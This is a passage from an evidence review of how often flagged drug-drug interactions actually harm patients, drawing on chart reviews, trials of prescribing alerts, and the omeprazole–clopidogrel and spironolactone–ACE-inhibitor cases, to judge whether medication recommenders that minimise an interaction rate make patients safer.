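The Australian researchers drew a random sample of 1,170 patients from three public hospitals in New South Wales. Five pharmacists used Stockley's to check the drugs each patient had on order on the same day, and counted every pair graded moderate or severe. They then judged how likely each interaction was to matter for that patient, and classed those rated "possible" or "likely" as clinically relevant.

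For the relevant interactions, the pharmacists checked whether the patient had received both drugs close enough together to interact. If so, they searched the record for signs of the harm that Stockley's describes, such as an abnormal test result, a symptom or an order for an antidote. Two clinical pharmacologists independently rated how plausible it was that the interaction had caused the harm, and how severe the harm was. A panel settled their disagreements.

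| Stage | Interactions | Share of potential interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | 15,860 | 100% |
| Clinically relevant | 4,285 | 27.0% |
| Relevant, and both drugs given in the relevant period | 2,904 | 18.3% |
| Probable or certain cause of harm | 76 | 0.5% |

The 76 harmful interactions occurred in 11 patients, or 0.9% of the sample. The number rises to 27 patients if it includes interactions that were only a possible cause of harm, and falls to three, none of whom had serious harm, if it includes only those that were a certain cause.

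The 11 injured patients had about seven harmful interactions each, probably because one injury was often attributed to several pairs. Four drugs that all promote bleeding form six pairs, so if a patient taking them bleeds, a reviewer can reasonably link the bleed to all six. Counting injured patients instead of harmful pairs gives about one for every 1,400 potential interactions.

### What makes an interaction matter

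The pharmacists used 26 contextual factors to separate relevant interactions from the rest. For example, a single dose of ibuprofen during a course of the steroid prednisone is unlikely to cause harm, but taking the two drugs together for weeks can cause stomach ulcers. Dose was the most common reason for dismissing an interaction and applied to 29.7% of those dismissed, while route of administration applied to 10.1%.

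In 55.3% of the relevant interactions, the patient was taking at least one other drug with the same effect. Kidney or liver impairment was a factor in 19.6%, and age in 14.0%.

The interaction rate is calculated from data that include these further drugs but not dose, route or kidney function. Yet it counts three drugs that all promote bleeding as three flagged pairs, the same as three unrelated minor interactions.

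The study is limited as evidence here because it excluded intensive care, where the patients in MIMIC-III and many of those in MIMIC-IV were treated. Intensive care patients take more drugs and more often have failing kidneys. Nearly two thirds of the study's sample were under 65, and about a fifth were children. The reviewers couldn't find harm that nobody wrote down or that appeared after discharge. They also searched for harm only where a pharmacist had already judged the interaction relevant, so they would not have counted an injury from a pair the pharmacist had wrongly dismissed.

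A low rate of harm doesn't mean that the pairs are harmless, because it counts only the harm that remained after doctors chose which patients should get the combination and nurses and pharmacists monitored them. During the study, the hospitals replaced paper charts with electronic ordering that had no interaction alerts. The share of potential interactions that were relevant barely changed (27.1% before, 26.9% after), but the share of relevant interactions in which the patient received both drugs fell from 72.9% to 61.9%. Staff seem to have withheld one of the drugs more often, perhaps because the electronic charts were easier to read. An interaction rate based on orders would not have shown this drop.

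### Older patients in primary care

In Sweden, too, only a small share of flags called for action. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients, and related medically justified actions* (Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues, 2022) examined 274 people aged 65 or over who took a median of seven drugs. The national interaction database, Janusmed, produced 405 alerts for 151 of them. Two doctors read the records and judged that 35 of the alerts, or about 9%, justified further action before the patient's next regular visit.

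| Janusmed grade | Meaning | Alerts | Further action justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | relevance uncertain or variable | 199 | 0 |
| C | relevant, manageable through dose or timing | 197 | 31 (16%) |
| D | relevant, combination best avoided | 9 | 4 (44%) |

The grades clearly carry information, though nine alerts are too few to say much about grade D.

For ten of the 35 alerts, the doctors would have switched to a drug with the same mechanism that interacts less. For nine, they would have had the patient take the two drugs at different times of day, and for eight, they would have ordered a laboratory test. They wanted to stop a drug without replacing it in only three cases, yet leaving out a drug class is the main way a recommender can avoid a flagged pair.

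Many of the other alerts concerned real interactions that someone was already managing. For instance, all 20 grade C alerts involving warfarin were for patients who had regular clotting tests. The patients' own doctors had also seen the alerts, so the low figure may partly reflect good responses to them. The study did not measure injuries. The two reviewers initially disagreed on 14% of the alerts (kappa 0.44), so even specialists differ somewhat on what counts as "clinically relevant".

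In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care in the United States, reviewers examined 496 interaction alerts that doctors had overridden. They judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, which leaves almost a third that weren't. The alert system had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Both choices would raise the share of flags that deserve attention.

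### Intensive care

The evidence from intensive care is more limited and harder to interpret. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) examined alerts for "contraindicated" combinations, the most severe kind, at a Boston hospital. In 43 cases, the doctor overrode the alert and the patient received both drugs. A pharmacist reviewed the charts and found no injuries.

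The absence of injuries in 43 cases is reassuring but weak evidence, because the true injury rate could still be as high as about 7% and only one person reviewed the cases. Twenty of the cases involved a drug that raises statin levels, as clarithromycin does with simvastatin. The muscle damage this can cause may take longer to develop than most patients spend in intensive care.

A larger study at the same hospital followed 2,448 overridden alerts of five types. For the interaction alerts in that study, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports 11.4 definite or potential injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones. These alerts were all for listed pairs, so the difference comes from the patient's circumstances.

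The contrast between appropriate and inappropriate overrides is probably somewhat overstated. Across all five types of alert, the reviewers found 56 injuries but considered only four definite, three of them allergic reactions. Most of the rest were heart tracings with a QT interval above 500 milliseconds, a surrogate measure that warns of a dangerous heart rhythm. The reviewers also used the patient's earlier QT interval to decide whether an override was appropriate, so a patient whose interval was already long was more likely both to have the override judged inappropriate and to exceed 500 milliseconds afterwards.

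However, one of those patients died. The patient arrived with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds and was taking the HIV drug ritonavir. Doctors added the antidepressant trazodone, along with quetiapine for agitation, and the patient's heart stopped. The reviewers could establish only that the combination might have been responsible.

Other studies suggest that interactions in intensive care do injure people. Klopotowska, Leopold and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse drug events caused by three high-risk drug-drug interactions*, used computer rules to select charts likely to contain an injury from interactions that hinder clotting, damage the kidneys or prolong the QT interval. For two of these three kinds of interaction, reviewers confirmed an injury in 76% and 57% of the selected charts. They considered the injuries severe and largely preventable. Because the charts were selected for likely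 injuries, these percentages are not the risk of injury from taking such a pair.

*Prevalence of clinically manifested drug interactions in hospitalized patients* (Santos, Macieira and colleagues, 2020) pooled ten studies and estimated that 9.2% of inpatients had an interaction with visible effects. Individual results ranged from 1.2% to 64%. The 64% came from the only intensive-care study, of 400 patients in India, and is hard to trust because the paper lists only 208 such interactions in that study, while 64% would be 256 patients. The pooled estimate also mixes different outcomes, since one of the ten studies counted any interaction that led a doctor to stop a drug or change a dose, whether or not the patient had come to harm.

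The chance that a flagged pair injures an intensive-care patient is unknown, but it is probably higher than on the Australian wards. In *Incidence, burden, and associated factors of severe potential drug–drug interactions*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) still describe even the severe potential interactions in intensive care as insufficiently characterized.

### A pair that is usually worth avoiding

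Doctors still can't ignore interactions. Taking warfarin with an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen is a well-documented danger. The painkiller irritates the stomach lining and weakens the platelets, while warfarin slows clotting. *A Shared Decision-making Tool for Drug Interactions* (Reese, Del Fiol and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that the combination raises the risk of bleeding in the gut up to twofold, and that up to 24% of patients on warfarin are prescribed such a painkiller.

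Even this pair would rarely show up as an injury in a chart review. Suppose 2 in 100 people on warfarin have a gut bleed each year and the painkiller doubles the risk. Taking both drugs for a year would then cause one extra bleed for every 50 patients. If the extra risk is spread evenly over the year, a one-week course would cause one for every 2,600. A doctor who prescribed the pair for a week at a time might never see a bleed it caused, but across a country it would put many people in hospital.

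The case for avoiding the pair depends on the alternatives as much as on the danger. Paracetamol, a lidocaine patch or physiotherapy is enough for many kinds of pain. For patients who need an anti-inflammatory drug, a tool designed by Reese and colleagues lists celecoxib as the one with the least bleeding risk and suggests adding a drug to protect the stomach. They tried the tool on four patients, using two invented cases. All four chose paracetamol and non-drug treatment for a person with several risk factors for bleeding. For a person whose only risk factor was warfarin, most kept the flagged pair, choosing a short course of celecoxib or ibuprofen with stomach protection. These choices seem reasonable, but a test with four volunteers can't show that they are safe.

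Janusmed also lists paracetamol, the obvious substitute for ibuprofen, as interacting with warfarin, because more than 2 grams a day over a long period may increase bleeding. Nine patients in the Swedish study triggered that alert, and the reviewers thought none of them needed anything beyond their regular clotting tests. If a table marks both pairs, replacing ibuprofen with paracetamol would make the patient considerably safer without changing the number of flagged pairs.

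### Clopidogrel with omeprazole

Clopidogrel stops platelets from clumping. People take it with aspirin after a heart attack or after getting a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. Both drugs can cause bleeding in the stomach, so doctors often add omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid.

Clopidogrel is inactive until liver enzymes convert it to its active form, and omeprazole blocks one of those enzymes, CYP2C19. Several laboratory studies found that platelets from patients on both drugs clumped more readily than platelets from patients on clopidogrel alone. This raised the fear that omeprazole would prevent bleeds but lead to more heart attacks.

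Some patient data supported this. *Co-prescription of Dual-Antiplatelet Therapy and Proton Pump Inhibitors*, a review, describes a 2009 study of heart attack survivors. Those who took clopidogrel with a proton-pump inhibitor such as omeprazole had a 40% higher risk of another heart attack within 90 days. The researchers found no increase with pantoprazole, a proton-pump inhibitor that has little effect on the enzyme. This makes it less likely that the higher risk arose only because people who need stomach protection tend to be sicker, since sicker patients would presumably have received pantoprazole too. The finding was a fair reason to worry, and *Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Responses to Clopidogrel* recounts that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency warned against the combination in 2010.

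The COGENT trial tested the combination directly. Bhatt, Cryer and colleagues (2010), in *Clopidogrel with or without Omeprazole in Coronary Artery Disease*, randomly assigned patients on aspirin and clopidogrel to add either omeprazole or a placebo. They analysed 1,876 patients in the omeprazole group and 1,885 in the placebo group. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which.

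Thirteen patients on omeprazole had a gastrointestinal event (a bleed, an ulcer or a similar complication), compared with 38 on placebo. Two patients on omeprazole and 15 on placebo had obvious bleeding from the upper gut. Almost the same number in each group had a cardiovascular event, 55 on omeprazole and 54 on placebo. Most of these events were procedures to reopen or bypass an artery. There were 14 heart attacks on omeprazole and 15 on placebo, and five people died in each group.

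Bleeds and heart attacks can go on the same scale if both are expressed per 1,000 patients. When the risk on placebo is p and the hazard ratio is h, the risk on omeprazole is

1 − (1 − p)ʰ

Patients on placebo had a 2.9% risk of a gastrointestinal event over 180 days. The hazard ratio for omeprazole was 0.34, which gives a risk of 1.0% on omeprazole, or 19 fewer events per 1,000 patients. The table shows the same calculation for the other outcomes and for both ends of each 95% confidence interval.

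| Outcome per 1,000 patients over 180 days | On placebo | Change with omeprazole | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal events | 29 | 19 fewer | 24 fewer to 11 fewer |
| Obvious upper-gut bleeding (included above) | 12 | 10 fewer | 12 fewer to 5 fewer |
| Cardiovascular events | 57 | 1 fewer | 18 fewer to 24 more |
| Heart attacks (included above) | 15 | 1 fewer | 8 fewer to 13 more |

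The best estimate clearly favours omeprazole, since it prevents bleeds and shows no visible harm to the heart. But the effect on the heart is much less certain than the benefit to the stomach, which is well established. The heart result is compatible with anything from a clear benefit to 24 extra events per 1,000 patients, which could outweigh the bleeds prevented. A 40% increase in heart attacks, as in the 2009 study, is well within that range.

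The range is wide because the trial ended early. Bhatt and colleagues had planned to continue until 143 patients had a gastrointestinal event, but the sponsor ran out of money after 51 had, with a median follow-up of 106 days. Patients took clopidogrel and omeprazole in a single pill that released omeprazole differently from the ordinary product. The American College of Cardiology's *Clopidogrel and the Optimization of Gastrointestinal Events Trial* (2010) notes that the result may not hold for the two drugs taken separately. About 2% to 3% of the patients probably had two inactive copies of the gene for CYP2C19, and the trial was far too small to show whether omeprazole is riskier for them.

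Doctors have interpreted the result differently. *Diretrizes da Sociedade Brasileira de Cardiologia sobre Angina Instável e Infarto Agudo do Miocárdio* (2021), the Brazilian cardiology guideline, stresses the trial's low statistical power and notes that many doctors still avoid omeprazole with clopidogrel. These doctors give patients at higher risk of bleeding ranitidine, an older acid-reducing drug, or pantoprazole if a proton-pump inhibitor is necessary. *In Hospital Assessment and Management of High Bleeding Risk* strongly advises a proton-pump inhibitor, especially with aspirin, and cites COGENT as evidence that omeprazole doesn't harm the heart. That goes further than Bhatt and colleagues, who wrote that they could not rule out a meaningful difference.

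Both sides would give patients at high risk of bleeding a drug to protect the stomach, and they disagree mostly about which one. Pantoprazole looks like a sensible choice because it should protect the stomach about as well as omeprazole, with less effect on the enzyme that activates clopidogrel. The reviewers recommended it for all four of the Swedish patients who took clopidogrel with omeprazole.

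A recommender that works with third-level ATC classes cannot make that switch. Omeprazole, pantoprazole and ranitidine are all in A02B, and clopidogrel is in B01A. If the table flags B01A with A02B, as in the second version of the worked training step, the penalty applies equally to all three stomach drugs, and the model can avoid the flagged pair only by dropping one of the classes. Among 1,000 patients like those in COGENT, leaving out stomach protection would lead to about 19 more gastrointestinal events in six months, with no demonstrated benefit to the heart.

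### Spironolactone with ACE inhibitors

Both the danger and the benefit are better established for the second pair, an angiotensin-converting-enzyme (ACE) inhibitor and spironolactone. ACE inhibitors relax the blood vessels and relieve a failing heart. They also reduce aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium. Spironolactone blocks the remaining aldosterone. Together the two drugs can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level, a condition called hyperkalaemia. Reference works generally list the pair as an interaction.

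The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), published in 1999, compared spironolactone with a placebo in 1,663 people with severe heart failure, nearly all of whom were already taking an ACE inhibitor. Over an average of two years, 386 of the 841 patients on placebo died (46%), compared with 284 of the 822 on spironolactone (35%). That is about 114 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, or one death prevented for every nine people treated. The second figure also appears in a French appraisal, CNGE's *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*.

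Severe hyperkalaemia occurred in 14 patients on spironolactone and 10 on placebo, according to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a review of heart-failure treatment. The difference, about five extra cases per 1,000 patients, is small enough to be due to chance. The death counts include anyone killed by excess potassium, so the 114 fewer deaths already account for any deaths the interaction caused.

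The results outside the trial were much worse. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescription claims to hospital admissions for older people in Ontario. Among patients on ACE inhibitors recently hospitalised for heart failure, spironolactone prescriptions rose from 34 per 1,000 in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 in late 2001, with most of the rise after RALES. Admissions for hyperkalaemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000, and deaths in those admissions from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. Juurlink and colleagues estimated that there were 560 more admissions and 73 more deaths in 2001 than if the earlier trend had continued.

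They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes. This result can't really show that the benefit seen in RALES had disappeared, though it is sometimes read that way. Only about 115 more patients in every 1,000 were taking the drug, so even the full benefit from the trial would have prevented about 13 deaths per 1,000 over two years, which is easy to miss in a series of population death rates.

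Doctors had also given the treatment to patients whom RALES would have excluded for poor kidney function or high potassium. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites a US study in which 31% of the patients who got spironolactone after RALES met one of those two exclusion criteria. HCPLive (2006) describes another group in which only two thirds of patients had their potassium and kidney function tested.

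Tayside, a region of Scotland with about 400,000 people, used far more spironolactone than Ontario and did not have the same trouble. *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) studied a comparable group there, patients on ACE inhibitors who had recently been in hospital for heart failure. The share taking spironolactone rose from 19.8% in early 1999 to 70.1% in late 2001, while the rate of potassium readings above 6 millimoles per litre fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients. By 2007 that rate was 2.9. There were two or three hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia in each quarter the paper reports.

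Wei and colleagues attribute this to monitoring. As the number of people on spironolactone doubled, so did the number of potassium tests among them, so each user still had about five tests every six months. Mildly raised potassium became more common but severe cases did not, as one would expect if doctors caught the problem early. Of the 578 patients whose potassium exceeded 6 millimoles per litre between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking the drug.

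This is an observational comparison between two health systems, and Wei and colleagues didn't adjust for differences between patients. It also doesn't show that the combination is safe for people with kidney disease. Three quarters of the heart-failure patients who developed hyperkalaemia in Tayside already had poor kidney test results. Still, monitoring is the most plausible explanation, and it has an advantage over a rule against prescribing the pair, because doctors can stop spironolactone only in the patients whose potassium rises.

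### What removing a pair does on balance

Removing a flagged pair means giving up a drug, and possibly replacing it. The change helps the patient if

h > b − s

where h is the expected harm from the interaction with whatever monitoring the patient gets, b is the net benefit of the dropped drug apart from the interaction, and s is the net benefit of the substitute, including any interactions of its own. All three have to be on the same scale, such as deaths or serious illness per 1,000 patients. If nothing replaces the drug, s is zero. Monitoring lowers h, so it makes removal harder to justify.

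Replacing ibuprofen for someone on warfarin is easy to justify in most cases. Paracetamol often works nearly as well, so b − s is close to zero and even a small risk of bleeding is enough reason to change. For someone on clopidogrel, stopping omeprazole without a substitute isn't justified, but switching to pantoprazole probably is. Stopping spironolactone for someone on an ACE inhibitor is far from justified for patients like those in RALES. The closest substitute, eplerenone, also raises potassium, so a switch wouldn't remove the need for monitoring. Stopping spironolactone could well be justified for someone with failing kidneys and no access to regular blood tests.

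The best choice changes the interaction rate in at most one of these cases. Each case starts with a prescription that contains the pair, and the pair is assumed to be flagged in the interaction table.

| Pair | Choice that seems best for most patients | Effect on the class-level interaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and ibuprofen | replace ibuprofen with paracetamol | may fall, but not if the table also marks warfarin's class with paracetamol's |
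| Clopidogrel and omeprazole | replace omeprazole with pantoprazole | none, since both are in A02B |
| Spironolactone and an ACE inhibitor, in severe heart failure | keep both and test potassium and kidney function | none |

These three pairs are well known, so they are probably not typical. The Australian figures give a rough idea of h for an ordinary flagged pair. About 0.5% of potential interactions there were a probable or certain cause of harm, most often in patients who had several at once. At that rate, dropping a drug to remove one interaction would be worthwhile only if going without the drug had less than a 1 in 200 chance of harming the patient equally. Few drugs that a doctor has a reason to order meet that condition, but some do, such as a sleeping pill that was left on the patient's list by mistake.

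The threshold would be higher in intensive care if interactions do more harm there, and a drug flagged with six others might be worth dropping even if a drug flagged with only one isn't. The figure also comes from interactions that Stockley's grades as moderate or severe, while most recommenders use a table built from forty rare side effects in TWOSIDES. Nobody has checked the pairs in that table against patients' charts in this way, so they could be more or less likely to cause harm.

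How often a model drops a needed drug therefore matters a lot. By the earlier estimate from SafeDrug's results, doctors had ordered more than half of the drug classes that the model stopped recommending when the target interaction rate went from its loosest setting to its strictest. SafeDrug's penalty doesn't make the model recommend a substitute. A doctor who reads the recommendations may notice that the stomach protection or the heart-failure drug is missing and add it. That would limit the harm but also restore the flagged pair.

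## Trials that tried to reduce interactions

The closest experimental evidence on removing interacting pairs comes from prescribing alerts. When a doctor orders a drug that interacts with another on the patient's list, the hospital's ordering software shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. Like a recommender's training program, the software looks up pairs in an interaction table, but it acts on real orders, so researchers can find out what happens to the patients.

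No comparable evidence seems to exist for medication recommenders. The developers of GAMENet, SafeDrug and EviDrug tested them only on recorded prescriptions. Ahmad Zuber, Che Roos and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, reviewed ten studies of software for reducing interactions and other prescribing errors. Only one of the ten concerns a recommender trained on hospital records to lower the interaction rate. Its developers also tested this model, StratMed, on recorded prescriptions from MIMIC-III. The reviewers say that models like these still need prospective testing against patient outcomes.

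That search is weak evidence that nobody has run such a test, because it found only one of the many published recommenders. Still, anyone presenting a new recommender would have good reason to cite a trial in which lowering the interaction rate improved patients' health, and the papers described so far rely on the rate itself.

### Effects on prescribing, injuries and deaths

Almost every hospital's software has interaction alerts, but few good trials have tested them. For *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (2025), Holbrook, Silva and colleagues searched for randomized trials and prospective cohort studies from 1990 to the end of 2024. They found eight studies, seven of them randomized, with 43,413 patients.

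Their pooled results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is the odds with alerts divided by the odds without them.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Injury from a targeted interaction | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

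If doctors without alerts change 10% of their orders for interacting drugs, an odds ratio of 2.08 would mean that doctors with alerts change 19%, with an interval of 10% to 32%. Alerts therefore probably change some prescriptions, though the effect could be close to zero.

The Australian chart review gives a plausible baseline of 9 injured patients per 1,000. At that rate, an odds ratio of 0.86 means about one fewer injured patient per 1,000, with an interval from four fewer to three more. This estimate is too imprecise to show that alerts are useless, because they might prevent more than 40% of these injuries or cause additional ones.

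In the pooled studies, 0.14% of patients with alerts died, compared with 0.07% of those without, but these rates are based on very few deaths. Even if the comparison included all 43,413 patients, in two groups of equal size, only about 45 died. The interval also includes no difference. With death rates this low, most of the patients can't have been critically ill, so the result has little bearing on intensive care.

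Few studies of alerts have checked patients' charts for injuries. Baysari, Li and colleagues did so at five Australian hospitals that were replacing paper charts with electronic records, and reported the results in a conference abstract, *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*. Two hospitals switched on interaction alerts and three did not. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 charts from six months before and six months after the change. The chart review of 1,170 patients described earlier covers the three hospitals without alerts, which were this study's control group.

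The control group matters because prescribing can change when a hospital introduces electronic records, with or without alerts. At the control hospitals, the share of relevant interactions in which the patient received both drugs fell even without alerts. If researchers had studied only the other two hospitals, they could have attributed a similar fall there to the alerts.

With the control group taken into account, alerts did not significantly change the rate of clinically relevant interactions or of injuries. Across all five hospitals, 200 of 37,229 potential interactions (0.5%) harmed the patient. If both reports define harm in the same way, the rate was similarly low in the two hospitals with alerts, at 124 of 21,369 (0.6%).

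Baysari and colleagues question whether alerts should focus on interactions at all, and they recommend a narrow range of alerts that take account of the patient's situation. Their doubt about interaction alerts goes a little further than their evidence, because the hospitals were not randomly assigned and injuries were so rare that the study could easily have missed a useful reduction.

### Fewer potential interactions, but not fewer relevant ones

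*Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm* (Young, Baysari and colleagues, 2026) is a later analysis of the same five hospitals. It is more directly relevant to the interaction rate because it reports potential and clinically relevant interactions separately. It covers 1,144 patients who received an opioid painkiller and at least one other drug. Some of these combinations are dangerous because opioids and many sedatives both slow breathing.

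According to Stockley's, 74.0% of the patients had at least one potential opioid interaction, and pharmacists found at least one clinically relevant interaction in 47.9%. Alerts lowered the odds that a patient had a potential interaction (odds ratio 0.55, interval 0.41 to 0.74) but did not noticeably change the odds of a clinically relevant one (1.06, interval 0.72 to 1.55).

Suppose that without alerts, 74% of patients had a potential interaction and 48% had a relevant one. With alerts, those shares would be 61% and 49%. Every relevant interaction is also a potential one, so the fall from 74% to 61% would come entirely from patients whose potential interactions weren't relevant, whose share would drop from 26% to 12%.

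A hospital that tracked only the number of patients with potential interactions would have concluded that its alerts were working well. A recommender's interaction rate could mislead in the same way, because it can fall without making patients safer if most of the flagged pairs the model avoids are harmless.

One possible explanation is that doctors responded to an alert when one of the drugs was easy to give up, such as a sleeping pill ordered just in case. A patient who has severe pain after surgery and also takes a sedating drug for epilepsy needs both the painkiller and the epilepsy drug, so the doctor will probably override the alert. Young and colleagues' figures can't confirm this because they don't include the reasons for each decision.

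The result is also less certain than it appears from the contrast between the two odds ratios. The interval for relevant interactions includes a fall from 48% to 40%, which would be worthwhile. Only 11 patients were injured, by a total of 38 interactions, so the analysis can't establish much about injuries. The analysis also counts patients with at least one interaction, while the interaction rate counts drug pairs.

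### Alerts for high-risk pairs only

Alerts can't prevent many interactions if doctors ignore them. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate that doctors override 79.8% of interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Doctors often have a good reason to override an alert, but those who see many irrelevant warnings may also start dismissing the important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Only five of the review's 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes.

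A Dutch trial tested whether showing fewer drug-interaction alerts would work better. Its protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019), describes how a panel of intensive-care doctors and hospital pharmacists would choose which drug pairs should trigger alerts. The panel started from interactions in the Dutch national database, selected by how often they occurred in intensive care and how severe they were. It would keep a pair if the combination required more than the usual monitoring or if doctors should always avoid it.

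In Bakker's doctoral thesis, *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (2023), experts judged 40% of the drug pairs they assessed not clinically relevant in intensive care. Many interactions are easier to manage there because staff monitor patients continuously. The standard interaction table for recommenders lacks this kind of clinical judgement.

Nine intensive-care units switched to the new alerts in random order, roughly one a month. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, lets researchers compare each unit with itself before the switch and with units still waiting, so they can separate the effect of the alerts from other changes over the year. Bakker and colleagues chose it partly because five of the units already had interaction alerts, which the researchers thought it would be unethical to take away.

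In those five units, the trial mostly switched off alerts that the panel considered irrelevant. The other four got interaction alerts for the first time. The overall result therefore combines the effect of introducing alerts with the effect of reducing their number. The protocol also included training and two reports comparing each unit's interactions with those of the others, which might have changed prescribing too.

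Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) report results for 9,887 patients in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch to tailored alerts and 26.2 after it. The rate was 26% lower after the switch, but a better estimate of the alerts' effect is the 12% reduction (interval 5% to 18%) found after adjusting for differences between units and patients.

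SafeDrug's interaction rate, by comparison, is 27% below the doctors' rate. The smaller Dutch reduction is considerably better evidence of improved safety, because it is based on drugs that patients received and on pairs that specialists consider dangerous. SafeDrug's figure is based on hypothetical prescriptions and a much cruder list of interactions.

The reduction in the Dutch trial was still in drug combinations, not in injuries. Bakker's thesis and *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, also report that patients spent less time in intensive care and that monitoring improved. Holbrook and colleagues mention only one study in which alerts shortened patients' stays, and it may well be the Dutch trial. They call the difference of three hours minor and possibly irrelevant.

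A shorter stay is hard to interpret without the number of deaths, because a patient who dies early also leaves the unit early. The protocol listed injuries from interactions as an outcome, but the abstracts of the trial and the thesis give no results for injuries or deaths.

The better monitoring may matter more than the shorter stay. In Tayside, regular potassium tests seem to have kept the combination of spironolactone and an ACE inhibitor fairly safe as its use grew. If the Dutch alerts led doctors to order more tests for the drug pairs they kept, those tests could have prevented injuries without changing the count of combinations. A recommender that outputs only a set of drugs can't prompt doctors to order tests.

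### A block that was hard to override

A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals tested a near-total block on prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them doctors in training, to the block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*).

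In the first group, the software blocked the order for the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The message told clinicians to contact the pharmacy in that case, or otherwise to stop the antibiotic if they wanted to order warfarin. Clinicians could also bypass the block by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, but they did so for only seven alerts.

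The block changed prescribing far more than ordinary alerts usually do. Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 alerts, or 57%. In the other group, the software silently recorded when an alert would have appeared, and clinicians dropped the order in 20 of 148 cases, or 14%. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

These percentages probably overstate how many patients avoided the combination, because the researchers counted a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That would include cases where the clinician reordered it an hour later, and perhaps cases where the clinician obtained it by calling the pharmacist.

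The block also delayed treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no record of an infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organization, also reported that none of the four was harmed.

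The hospital's ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial early. Before the trial began, the board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding the block from the comparison group was ethical.

The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients. If the four patients with delays were among them, about one in 13 patients affected by the block waited for or missed a necessary drug. The delays could still have been worth it if the block prevented serious bleeding. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether it did, because finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

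Some patients waited days for treatment, even though this was a favourable case for a block. The researchers picked a single pair of drugs well known to be dangerous together. Clinicians could see what the software had blocked and why, and they had two ways around it.

### Evidence that alerts help patients

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reached a more encouraging conclusion than Holbrook and colleagues. Their review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, included 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. Of the 11 studies that reported patient outcomes, seven found a benefit. Bell and colleagues conclude that better prescribing seems to help patients, and they encourage hospitals to keep investing in alerts.

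Most of the seven studies tested something other than interaction alerts, however.

| Benefit to patients | What the alerts were about |
|---|---|
| Shorter stay in intensive care (the Dutch trial) | interactions |
| Fewer serious injuries from drugs | interactions, allergies and laboratory results |
| Shorter hospital stay | doses |
| Lower risk of injury | the patient's condition and the choice of drug |
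| Fewer falls | doses, laboratory results and the choice of drug |
| Less kidney impairment | laboratory results |
| Fewer prolonged QT intervals | the patient's condition |

Only the first two studies included interaction alerts. In the second, Bell and colleagues found no effect of the interaction alerts on prescribing, so the other alerts probably prevented the injuries. The shorter stay in the Dutch trial is therefore the only benefit in the table that clearly came from interaction alerts.

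The other four studies with patient outcomes were less favourable. Two found no significant effect, and the third was the Philadelphia trial. In the fourth, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced alerts to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics, although its authors considered the new rate acceptable.

Interaction alerts have improved prescribing less often than several other types of alert. Bell and colleagues could isolate the effect of interaction alerts in 10 studies, and prescribing improved in 5 of them. It improved in 4 of 4 studies of allergy alerts, 9 of 11 studies of alerts based on laboratory results, and 6 of 7 studies of dose checks. One likely reason is that these other alerts use a fact about the patient or the order, such as a kidney test result or a dose ten times too high, whereas a standard interaction alert appears whenever two interacting drugs are on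 the same medication list.

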